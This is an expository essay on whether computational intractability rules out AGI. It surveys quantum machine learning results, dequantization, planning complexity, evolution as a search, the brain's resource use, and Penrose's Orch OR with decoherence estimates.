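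The second result uses pseudorandom functions. Each function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function in polynomial time. Suppose a quantum learner could study such a function and then correctly predict its output on a new input slightly more than half the time. On a truly random function, it would be right almost exactly half the time. Repeating this test on an unknown function would show which kind it was, so the functions would not be pseudorandom. The proof works even if the learner can query the function in superposition.

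For two-layer networks, the functions to learn are those that decrypt messages. An attacker with only the public key can encrypt known messages as training examples, then use the learner to decrypt a new encrypted message. Nobody knows an efficient way to put all possible encryptions into superposition, so Arunachalam and colleagues use a collection of $L^3$ encrypted messages, where L is the number of examples the learner needs. Adding the new message to the collection would change each quantum example so little that, for L = 1,000, the probability of any outcome would change by at most about 0.1%. The learner must therefore do almost as well on the new message as if it had been in the collection.

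These theorems allow the learner to output any efficient program, not just a short one. This closes a gap in the argument about Ingenia, who could avoid Hirahara's hard cases by buying more memory. Even with plenty of memory, a quantum Ingenia would still fail to learn some functions that a small neural network can compute. But the theorems need a stronger assumption, since learning with errors could be tractable for quantum computers even if NP-hard problems are not.

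Guerzhoy's objection still applies. The hard networks have secret keys built into their weights, and nobody has shown that the functions behind human speech or vision resemble them.

### Linear algebra on thirty qubits

Fitting a model to data often means solving a huge system of linear equations. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving such systems, known as HHL. It stores N numbers as the amplitudes of about $\log_2 N$ qubits, so thirty qubits are enough for a billion unknowns. Under the right conditions, its running time grows only as a power of log N.

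A system with two unknowns shows the idea:

$$1.5x + 0.5y = 1, \qquad 0.5x + 1.5y = 0.$$

The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The left-hand side doubles (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. To undo this, we halve the first part and keep the second, which gives (x, y) = ¼(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (0.75, −0.25). HHL uses interference to find the stretching factor of every part at once, then divides each part by its factor.

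The algorithm leaves the solution encoded in the state of the qubits instead of printing it. Here the amplitudes are in the ratio 0.75 to −0.25, so a measurement gives "x" with probability 90% and "y" with probability 10%. Learning all of a billion unknowns would take at least about a billion runs, which removes the advantage. HHL is therefore useful only for a summary of the solution, such as a weighted average. It also needs a matrix with few non-zero entries in each row and no huge difference between the largest and smallest stretching factors.

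Under these conditions the advantage is probably real. Huang, Choi and colleagues note in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (2026) that it follows from the widely believed conjecture that BQP is larger than BPP. But getting the data into the qubits is a problem. Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which can look up many stored numbers in superposition. According to Huang and colleagues, the best known error-corrected design needs an amount of hardware and time proportional to the number of stored values. A QRAM for a billion numbers would then need so much supporting hardware that ordinary processors of similar size could often do the whole computation.

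### Classical algorithms that caught up

HHL inspired hundreds of quantum algorithms for machine learning. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published one that recommends products to customers, apparently exponentially faster than any classical method. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for the same task that also runs in time polynomial in the logarithm of the amount of data.

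Tang noticed that a data structure good enough to load numbers quickly into qubits also helps a classical computer. Take two long lists of numbers, x and y, whose squares each add up to 1. Their inner product, $\sum_i x_i y_i$, measures how similar they are. A quantum computer can estimate it from two small quantum states. The same data structure lets a classical computer pick position i with probability $x_i^2$. If it then calculates $y_i/x_i$, the average result is

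$$\sum_i x_i^2 \cdot \frac{y_i}{x_i} = \sum_i x_i y_i.$$

The standard deviation of a single result is at most 1, so 10,000 samples give the answer to within about 0.01, however long the lists are. Tang extended this sampling to large tables that a few simple patterns can closely approximate, as a few tastes might explain most customers' purchases. Later work removed the exponential advantage of several other quantum algorithms, but not HHL's advantage on sparse matrices with many important patterns.

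Spiropulu and Neven describe a quantum method for training certain wide neural networks. With n training examples, about as many weights, and t passes through the data, they estimate that classical training takes $t n^2$ steps and quantum training takes $n + t\log n$. For a trillion examples and a thousand passes, the classical method would take $10^{27}$ steps and the quantum method about $10^{12}$, nearly all of them to load the data once. But they compare the quantum method with only one standard classical method, and they assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM) that answers each query in about log n steps. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build one with error correction using a reasonable amount of resources. Even with such a memory, the quantum method would only make training faster, not make an intractable problem tractable, because the classical method in this example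 already takes polynomial time.

### Less memory instead of less time

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) describes quantum oracle sketching, a method that avoids QRAM by never storing the data. The computer reads one classical example, rotates part of its quantum state slightly and discards the example.

Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and the computer must reverse the sign of the amplitude of every 1. It reads a random entry a million times, so each entry comes up about 1,000 times. Each time it reads a 1, it rotates that entry's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. After 1,000 rotations, the total is 180 degrees, which reverses the sign. The number of rotations varies by chance by about 32, so the final angle is typically off by about 6 degrees, and more data reduces this error. An algorithm that uses this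 operation Q times needs a number of examples proportional to $NQ^2$, where N is the size of the table.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer whose size is polynomial in log D can learn to classify from N items with D features each, using roughly N examples. No classical machine with fewer than about $D^{0.99}$ units of memory can do the same. Each item must have few non-zero features, the equations for fitting the data must be well behaved, and a simple linear rule must fit the labels to some extent. The guarantee covers only new items that lie clearly on one side of the boundary. Similar theorems hold for solving linear equations and for finding the main direction in which data vary.

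The classical limit comes from counting bits. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which every useful fact is spread over successive blocks of N examples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry only S bits from one block to the next, so after M examples it has gathered at most about SM/N useful bits. If the task requires $Q_C$ bits, then

$$MS \ge \text{constant} \times N Q_C.$$

The quantum computer uses about $NQ^2$ examples, so a classical machine with the same number of examples needs memory of at least about $Q_C/Q^2$. For Forrelation, the problem about correlated black boxes, $Q$ is a constant and $Q_C$ is nearly $N$. The proof does not rely on any conjecture about complexity classes and would hold even if BPP equalled BQP.

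This saves memory rather than time. A classical computer that can store the data takes about as long as the quantum one, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker. A classical computer with too little memory needs more than polynomially many examples if the data keep changing, but adding memory removes that requirement. Polynomial-time classical algorithms can already use enough memory to hold their input, so the result doesn't make any intractable problem tractable.

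Zhao and colleagues estimate that, for data on film reviews and gene activity in blood cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. They calculated the expected accuracy from their theorems instead of running the full quantum circuits, and compared it with that of general-purpose classical methods, not ones designed for these data. The team writes in *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers post explaining the work, that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

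### Data that are quantum to begin with

Quantum computers' clearest advantages in learning are in learning about quantum systems. A physicist can measure a qubit along a vertical or a horizontal axis, but measuring along one destroys the information about the other. With two identical copies, a single joint measurement can show whether they agree along each axis. Repeating this on fresh pairs shows how strongly the qubit points along each axis, but not in which direction.

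A system of n qubits has $4^n$ properties of this kind. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a learner can estimate the strength of any of them using a number of copies that grows in proportion to n, if the learner stores the copies in a quantum memory and measures them together. Measuring each copy separately takes exponentially many. Because the gap is in the number of copies measured, no amount of classical computing afterwards can close it. The team also demonstrated a large advantage using up to 40 qubits on a noisy Google processor.

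Spiropulu and Neven conclude that parts of the physical world are effectively invisible without a quantum computer. They imagine quantum sensors, used for example to search for dark matter, that would pass what they detect to a quantum processor without measuring it first. Engineers would still have to build such sensors and find a way to transfer their quantum states to the processor.

Quantum computers could also produce training data for AI models that run on ordinary computers. Spiropulu and Neven compare them to a laboratory for experiments on molecules or fusion fuel that are too difficult or expensive to do directly. A model trained on the results could then make fast predictions without a quantum computer.

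These advantages would give an AI abilities that humans lack, but they don't make AGI easier to build if AGI means having the range of human abilities. People learn chemistry without storing quantum states in their heads, and the recordings a machine might learn human behaviour from are classical data.

### Planning

Planning offers less hope of a large quantum advantage. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in a standard formalism. If a quantum computer could decide this in polynomial time, it could do the same for every problem in PSPACE by first translating it into a planning problem. Since PSPACE contains BQP, BQP would then equal PSPACE.

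If BQP equaled PSPACE, it would contain NP and every level of the polynomial hierarchy. A quantum computer could then quickly answer questions with a long series of alternations, such as whether White can force a win within a hundred moves. Nobody has proved that BQP and PSPACE differ, but assuming that they do is safer than assuming that NP does not lie inside BQP, because the second assumption implies the first.

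If plans can have only polynomially many steps, and each step is easy to check, the problem is in NP and Grover's algorithm gives its usual square-root speedup. A robot with 10 possible actions has $10^{20}$ plans of 20 steps, which Grover's algorithm can search in about eight billion repetitions. A classical planner can sometimes search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the searches meet after ten steps each, checking about ten billion sequences in each direction. This requires a single goal situation and actions that the planner can trace backwards, but where it works, the quantum computer has little or no advantage.

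Many AI systems learn to act by trial and error, called reinforcement learning. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, review studies in which quantum effects made an agent's decisions quadratically faster. They point out that learning also depends on how many times the agent interacts with its surroundings, which faster decisions don't reduce. A robot can't try every way of opening a real door in superposition. It could do so in a simulated world on the quantum computer, but the simulation would have to be accurate without needing more computation than the machine can provide.

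We can infer little about AGI from the worst-case result about planning alone. People can't solve every planning problem either, and they manage daily life by breaking familiar tasks into short steps. A machine with human-level planning would need to do the same, which may be tractable on any kind of computer.

### Will AI need quantum computers?

Spiropulu and Neven expect AI and quantum computing to merge before AI turns 100, which they date to around 2050. Their most general argument is that the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations physics allows. They give factoring and the simulation of quantum systems as tasks that AI on classical hardware cannot do efficiently.

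The argument is plausible for those tasks, but it shows only that a quantum computer would be a valuable tool. An AI running on ordinary chips could send a factoring problem to a quantum computer and read the answer, just as a human cryptographer could. The argument's evidence that classical AI can't factor efficiently is about fifty years of failure to find a fast method. That record is weaker evidence about what AI will find now that AI systems have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which had withstood decades of human effort.

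Their prediction about games is more doubtful. They think an AI with a quantum computer could plausibly beat a purely classical one at chess or Go, because choosing a move is a form of optimisation. A square-root speedup would let a program look up to twice as many moves ahead with the same number of steps. But classical chess programs already get much of this benefit by skipping moves that can't affect the result, and each of their steps is far faster than an error-corrected quantum one.

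Spiropulu and Neven answer "We don't know yet" when asked whether the theoretical advantages of quantum methods for machine learning matter in practice. Researchers discovered by experiment that neural networks work well, and still can't fully explain why, so quantum versions might also turn out better than the theory predicts. Testing them on useful amounts of data will require much larger quantum computers. For now, Spiropulu and Neven list no practical advantage in generating images, and they count a demonstration on real data among the open challenges for quantum classifiers.

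Grabowska and Gunia conclude, by contrast, that quantum technology offers no clear route to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue that a leap to superintelligence seems to require crossing two barriers, one between computable and uncomputable problems and the other between tractable and intractable ones. Quantum computers can't cross the first because a Turing machine can simulate them, given enough time. They probably can't cross the second for NP-complete problems either, and measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, however many amplitudes the qubits have.

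The weak point is the demand that a machine cross both barriers. Factoring a 2,048-bit number is computable, since trying every possible divisor would eventually succeed, but that would take far too long. Shor's algorithm makes factoring it feasible without computing anything a Turing machine can't. The limit on measurement doesn't prevent this, because the smaller factor has at most 1,024 bits. Grabowska and Gunia praise Shor's algorithm, but they say that before it, no machine could solve factoring in finite time, which confuses intractable problems with uncomputable ones.

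Hypercomputation would matter only if intelligence required solving uncomputable problems. Grabowska and Gunia mention arguments by Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding requires this, but they treat the question as open. If those arguments were right, ordinary digital computers would fail too, however fast they were. Otherwise, uncomputability is irrelevant, and the question is whether quantum computers speed up the particular computations that intelligence requires.

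Grabowska and Gunia reject a quantum route through Bayesian inference partly because, they write, BQP does not overlap with NP. The two classes do overlap, since both contain all of P and both contain factoring. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly give the conjecture as BQP not containing all of NP. If that is true, no quantum computer can do Bayesian inference efficiently on every network, but either a quantum or a classical computer might do it efficiently on the networks that an intelligent machine would use.

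They also write that quantum supremacy does not appear feasible. The physicist John Preskill introduced that term for a quantum computer's ability to do a task that a classical one practically can't, even if the task is useless. Huang and colleagues, including Preskill, report that Google's Willow processor has since achieved it by sampling the outputs of a random 103-qubit circuit in a few minutes. They say this would take a classical computer much longer than the age of the universe.

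A narrower version of Grabowska and Gunia's conclusion still holds despite these objections. They ask supporters of a quantum route to name an algorithm for general reasoning and show that it runs better on quantum hardware, and so far nobody has named one. The tasks with the best evidence for an exponential quantum speedup, such as factoring and simulating molecules, are ones that people do badly, so a machine could match human abilities without being good at those tasks. Grabowska and Gunia also find no good evidence that the mind itself depends on quantum effects.

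## What the human brain shows

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. Anyone who claims that general intelligence takes infeasible resources has to explain how the brain manages. The argument from its existence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. It has general intelligence.
3. It runs on feasible resources.
4. Therefore some physical system has general intelligence and runs on feasible resources.

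Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can reject the first premise, but van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. The argument works whatever kind of computation thinking is. It doesn't show that people can build such a system, or that a digital computer could do what the brain does.

The brain also doesn't show that physical systems can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. A person is far worse than a laptop at finding which of 100 thirty-digit numbers add up to a given total. People have general intelligence anyway, so it evidently doesn't require a fast method for every case of a hard problem.

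### Running a mind and finding one

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a mind may be easy to run, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Their theorem is only about the search for a mind, which they argue no one can feasibly complete.

They also argue that behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Someone who sees a shuffled pack of cards and then the same pack in order can't tell which of many sorting methods was used. This is a problem for scientists who want to know how the brain works, but it matters less to engineers, because AI-by-Learning accepts any program that behaves as a human might.

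The distinction between running and finding is sound, but the way children learn complicates it. A child learns within a few years to speak and act as people do, largely from the behaviour of a few people nearby. If a digital computer can efficiently simulate a newborn's brain, that simulation is a feasible method for learning human-like behaviour. Children get more than samples, since they can ask questions and see how others react, but their success still suggests that a learner with the right starting point can learn human behaviour. The hard part would then be finding that starting point, as evolution did.

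### Evolution as a search

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, asked how hard it was for evolution to give minds the right shortcuts for making decisions. A mind can't always choose the action with the highest expected value, because doing so is intractable in general. Three theories in cognitive science propose minds that avoid the calculation. In one, minds make the best use of limited time and memory. In another, they use a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and in the third, they are large collections of specialised modules. All three theories rely on evolution to supply the shortcuts.

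In their formal version of evolution's task, S is the set of situations an animal may face, p(s) is how it perceives situation s, and C is the mind, which turns perceptions into actions. A function m scores the actions in each situation from 0 to 1. Evolution has to find a mind of the permitted type whose average score is high enough:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\,s\big) \ge v_{\min}.$$

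The threshold $v_{\min}$ can be low, so the mind need not be the best possible. Rich and colleagues proved that the task is still NP-hard for all three types of mind, using reductions from a known NP-hard puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of possible teams of three and asks for a selection in which everyone belongs to exactly one chosen team.

A mind that tries to calculate the best action every time is comparatively easy to evolve, because a short, fixed program can list every action, work out each one's expected value and pick the highest. But such a mind would take far too long to decide. The animal, rather than evolution, has to do the hard computation in this theory, unlike in the first three.

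Rich and colleagues argue that evolution is subject to the limits of tractable computation even if it works by random mutation and has no goal, because those limits also apply to randomised processes. This is reasonable, since most theorists expect randomness to add little computing power.

Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia proof is better. The theorem shows that no tractable process finds a good mind for every possible set of situations, and its reductions build situations out of puzzles about teams. Nobody has shown that life on Earth presents situations of that kind. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is somehow "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, in that the tasks it presents tend to be solvable. They also guess that evolution only partly shaped how minds work, and that minds flexibly configure their own strategies. If the world is friendly to evolution in this way, engineers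 trying to build minds may benefit too.

A rough count supports the idea that evolution had help from its surroundings. Suppose $10^{20}$ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, with a new generation every year for 600 million years. That makes about $6 \times 10^{28}$ lifetimes, or $2^{96}$. If each had been a random guess at a complete design, that would have been enough guesses to get only about 96 yes-or-no choices right. The human genome can encode about six billion. Many of those choices don't matter, but evolution must have reached the brain through a long series of simpler designs that were useful in themselves.

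### Luck and observer selection

Another possibility is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats designing an AGI as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length. Evolution would then have had almost no chance of producing general intelligence on any one planet. In an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and we would find ourselves on a planet where it had, however unlikely that was, because only those planets would have anyone to ask the question.

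This hypothesis has a timing problem, because a step that needs extraordinary luck should usually take a long time to occur, but human intelligence seems to have developed quickly from that of chimp-like ancestors. The author therefore proposes that intelligence has an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard one, which appeared by luck. In this account, once the hard module had replaced a cruder part with the same function, selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. The wait for the hard module could still have been long if the last precondition for it was the hand, which the author dates to about 100 million years ago.

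One commenter on the post objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem to be self-aware, so the lucky step would have to have happened earlier. Another noted that engineers need any sufficiently intelligent program, not the shortest one. The author conceded that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general problem takes exponential time, and later called the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

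In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that observer selection can't explain away the evidence from other animals. Our existence required our own ancestors to become intelligent, but it didn't require crows and octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, to be good at solving problems too. Much of the path to intelligence therefore can't have been very improbable, though the last part might have been, because no other species has gone as far as humans.

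AI progress is evidence against the claim that only astronomical luck could produce the hard module. If the claim were true, engineers shouldn't have been able to build systems that write fluently, program and prove major theorems after a few decades of work. A supporter of the claim could reply that these systems learned from the products of human minds, or that they still lack the hard module. But the second reply becomes less convincing as the systems become able to do more.

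### Is the brain a digital computer?

Evolution may also have produced a kind of machine that digital computers can't efficiently imitate. Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that resemble digital signals in that they either occur or don't. But a spike can occur at any moment, and neurons often convey information by how frequently they fire.

In 2013 the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that the brain performs a third kind of computation, neither digital nor analog. Nobody has found a convincing way to divide a series of spikes into the symbols that digital computation requires. Each spike is also all or nothing, unlike the smoothly varying signals of an analog computer.

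The philosopher Corey Maley instead defines a representation as analog if it uses larger quantities to stand for larger quantities, even if it changes in steps. A watch hand that jumps once a second still represents time by its angle. By this definition, a neuron that fires faster as a sound gets louder is analog, even though its spikes are discrete.

Both views may be right, but neither implies that the brain can do anything in polynomial time that a digital computer can't. The analog machines with that power need extremely precise quantities, and neurons are noisy. Suppose a neuron fires at random moments, on average 100 times a second, and another neuron responds to the number of spikes in a tenth of a second. The count will be about 10, but it will typically vary by about 3 from one tenth of a second to the next, so a simulation gains nothing by calculating the firing rate to ten decimal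 places.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, aren't very precise either. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from a piece of rat brain that synapses have about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each can store about 4.7 bits. At that precision, the roughly $10^{14}$ synapses in a human brain would fill about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Some supporters of quantum theories of the mind also doubt that synapses are analog in any strong sense. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, point out that synapses release their chemical signals in whole packets.

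As with other noisy analog machines, a digital simulation of the brain only has to behave as the brain might have, without following its exact path. How much computing that would take is less certain. If each synapse receives about one signal a second, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second has 10,000 operations for each signal. That may be plenty, or far too little if the chemistry inside each neuron matters in detail. Polynomial time doesn't settle this, because a human brain has a fixed size and a polynomial-time simulation could still be a billion times too slow to be useful. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the brain.

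### Penrose's argument

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no digital computer can simulate human understanding, however fast it is. His argument, which develops Lucas's, uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose a program F accepts exactly the mathematical statements that some mathematician can recognise as true, and never accepts a false one. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true exactly when F never accepts it. If F accepted G, then G would be false, but F never accepts a false statement. So F never accepts G, and G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, which contradicts the assumption that F accepts everything the mathematician can recognise as true.

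The last step is weak because the mathematician can't conclude that G is true without knowing that F never accepts a falsehood. A program that captured all of a person's mathematical ability might be far too complicated for that person to check. Otherwise, the mathematician can conclude only that G is true if F makes no mistakes, and F can accept that statement too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that accurately imitated a mathematician would make them too, and the argument doesn't apply to such a program.

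Penrose's conclusion concerns computability, not speed. If he is right, the brain does something that a Turing machine couldn't do in any amount of time. A quantum computer couldn't do it either, so Penrose looks for an explanation in undiscovered physics. He proposes that gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse and that the outcome is uncomputable.

With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose developed this into a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It places the superpositions in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can take different shapes. A superposition of shapes collapses after a time of about

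$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and $E_G$ is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of matter. In the theory, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. More tubulin means more energy and a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that Hameroff and Penrose first chose a time of 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. This requires about $2 \times 10^{10}$ tubulins, or a few thousand neurons' worth, to share one quantum state for that long.

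### How long a superposition could last

A superposition is hard to preserve in a warm, wet brain. If a molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule carries away information about where the particle is. The superposition then stops having any observable effect, a process physicists call decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so the superposition would put a million ions in two places at once. Other particles strike each ion about $10^{14}$ times a second, and one collision with any of the ions is enough to destroy the superposition. It would therefore last about $10^{-20}$ seconds, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if firing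 moved only one ion, the superposition would last only about $10^{-14}$ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrically charged kink that travels along the cylinder and is in two places at once. The electric pull of a nearby ion destroys the superposition after about

$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\,a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{N q_e^2\,s}.$$

Here a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, T the temperature, N the number of elementary charges in the kink and s the distance between the kink's two positions. The other symbols are physical constants. The formula gives about $10^{-13}$ seconds. Tegmark concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain as a classical neural network.

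Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about firing neurons but say he tested the wrong model of microtubules. In Orch OR, the tubulin's atomic nuclei are displaced by only about their own width, so the separation s is about ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed. They also treat tubulin as having a positive and a negative end instead of a large net charge, and they account for how water weakens electric forces. These changes lengthen the estimated decoherence time to between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds. If a protein gel and a layer of ordered water shield the microtubules, they estimate up to a tenth of a second.

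Other estimates of how long quantum states last in microtubules vary widely. *Quantum Models of Mind* recalculated the time with two models and got $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-16}$ seconds. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, treat the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that protects quantum states and get about $10^{-6}$ seconds.

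| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$ |
| Tegmark | A charged kink in a microtubule | $10^{-13}$ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule states, in two models | $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-9}$ |
| Mavromatos and colleagues | Microtubule states in a protective cavity | $10^{-6}$ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Shapes of tubulin | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
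| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with gel and ordered water | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

Only the last estimate reaches the 25 milliseconds that the original theory requires, and it depends on shielding that nobody has shown to protect quantum states in a living brain. Later versions of Orch OR need only $10^{-7}$ seconds. But a faster collapse requires a larger superposition, here about $10^{15}$ tubulins, which is more exposed to its surroundings.

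Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, whereas cooling normally protects quantum states. This criticism is fair, but their own estimates use a modified version of the formula that has the same defect. Their reply therefore shows that Tegmark's figure for microtubules depends on his model, but not that the true figure is long enough.

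### Fluorescent proteins and anaesthetised rats

Recent experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. Ma and Wang report that in one experiment this energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, farther than ordinary hopping between molecules easily explains. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Another group found that large networks of tryptophan can emit light cooperatively, an effect called superradiance. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) calls that result astonishing because fluorescence takes nanoseconds, ten thousand times longer than Tegmark's estimate of how long quantum states last in microtubules.

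These effects are much smaller than Orch OR needs. The energy travels less than the length of one pair of joined tubulins, about 8 nanometres, while the original theory needs billions of these pairs in a single quantum state. In the simulations of *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), quantum coherence in one type of light-emitting state spread across a perfectly regular microtubule, but broke up into small, separate regions when the structure had realistic irregularities.

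Orch OR also predicts that anaesthetics work by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning upright under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The experimenters measuring this didn't know which injections contained the drug.

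However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds over a long series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main experiment, but an experiment that gave the drug to only half the rats from the start would have been more convincing. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the study, writes in *Conscious active inference II* that a later study in mice confirmed that such drugs interact with isoflurane. He also writes that patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy were slightly resistant to anaesthesia.

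Even if anaesthetics act on microtubules, the mechanism need not be quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport material, so a drug that stabilises them could change a rat's response in many ordinary ways. Ma and Wang note that most of the direct evidence for quantum effects comes from preparations outside a living brain, and call for replication by independent laboratories.

None of these experiments tests Penrose's claim that understanding is uncomputable. Even if microtubules were excellent quantum computers, they would compute only what a Turing machine can. Orch OR is also mainly a theory of consciousness, and a machine might have the range of human abilities without being conscious. A program has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, the field on which Penrose based his argument. He could reply that the program doesn't understand its proofs, but that would mean understanding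 isn't necessary for finding them.

### If the brain needs special hardware

If a digital computer can simulate the brain efficiently, running a mind doesn't require analog or quantum hardware, though such hardware might save energy. Efficient digital simulation is probably possible, because neurons are noisy and quantum states in the brain decohere quickly.

If the brain does something that digital computers can't do efficiently, engineers could in principle build another machine that does it. They would need a quantum computer if the brain relied on ordinary quantum computation, or a device that used the same undiscovered physics as the brain if Penrose were right. A digital AGI might still be possible, since a machine can have the same abilities as a brain without working in the same way.

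The brain's existence doesn't show that such a machine is easy to design in either case. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, so there is a compact set of instructions for growing a brain. But those instructions work only inside a living cell, and knowing their length doesn't help anyone write a different set.

Copying a brain would avoid the search for a design and fall outside the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which covers only learning from samples of behaviour. *Computation complexity of AGI design* concludes that reverse-engineering the brain may be the only route to AGI if designing one from scratch is intractable. Grabowska and Gunia discuss a similar idea, mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a machine. They consider it unknown whether classical computers would be powerful enough.

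Scanning a human brain in enough detail to simulate it is difficult. Researchers published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Nobody can yet measure these properties across a whole human brain.

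## How strong an impossibility claim would have to be

A claim that AGI is impossible may concern digital computers, quantum computers or every machine that physics allows. The more machines it covers, the more it has to assume. Suppose somebody had shown that building AGI means solving an NP-hard problem in full generality. (Nobody has, and Guerzhoy's objection is that human behaviour may be one of the easier cases.) The claim would then need these assumptions:

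| Claim about an NP-hard problem | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No classical computer solves it in polynomial time | NP does not lie inside BPP |
| No quantum computer does | NP does not lie inside BQP |
| No noisy analog computer does | NP does not lie inside BPP, and classical computers can efficiently simulate all such machines |
| No physically realisable machine does | No physical process, known or unknown, solves NP-hard problems efficiently |
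| No conceivable machine does | No assumption is enough, because the claim is false |

The claim about quantum computers implies the one about classical computers. It probably also implies the one about noisy analog computers, because they obey quantum physics, and most theorists expect a quantum computer to be able to simulate known physics efficiently.

A problem cannot be intractable for all conceivable machines if its questions have definite answers. In 1939 Turing described an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers every question of a certain kind in one step. An oracle for subset sum involves no contradiction, and neither does one that tells whether any ordinary program will stop. We can also imagine a box that takes samples of human behaviour and prints a short program that imitates it. Anyone who calls AGI intractable for all machines must therefore mean all machines that could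 exist, which requires a claim about what physics allows.

### Machines from speculative physics

Some small changes to known physics would make NP-complete problems tractable, so a universal claim has to rule them out.

One such change concerns quantum mechanics, where operations on amplitudes are linear. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd worked out what a computer could do if some of these operations were slightly nonlinear. For example, it could find out whether any subset of a hundred numbers adds up to a given total, when at most one does. As Aaronson explains, the computer can test all the subsets in superposition and then use ordinary quantum operations and a measurement to combine the results in a single qubit. If no subset works, the qubit is exactly 0, and if one does, it also has an amplitude of about $10^{-30}$ for 1. Linear operations can't move these two states further apart,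 but a suitable nonlinear gate can roughly double the difference. After about a hundred such gates, a measurement can tell the two cases apart.

With error-free nonlinear gates of every kind, a quantum computer could solve the problems in PSPACE, and no others, in polynomial time. But the gates would also amplify errors, and an initial error of $10^{-20}$ would be ten billion times larger than the signal. Abrams and Lloyd claimed that their method didn't need such extreme precision, but Aaronson wasn't convinced. There are also physical reasons to doubt that such gates are possible. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals, and experiments have found no sign of nonlinearity.

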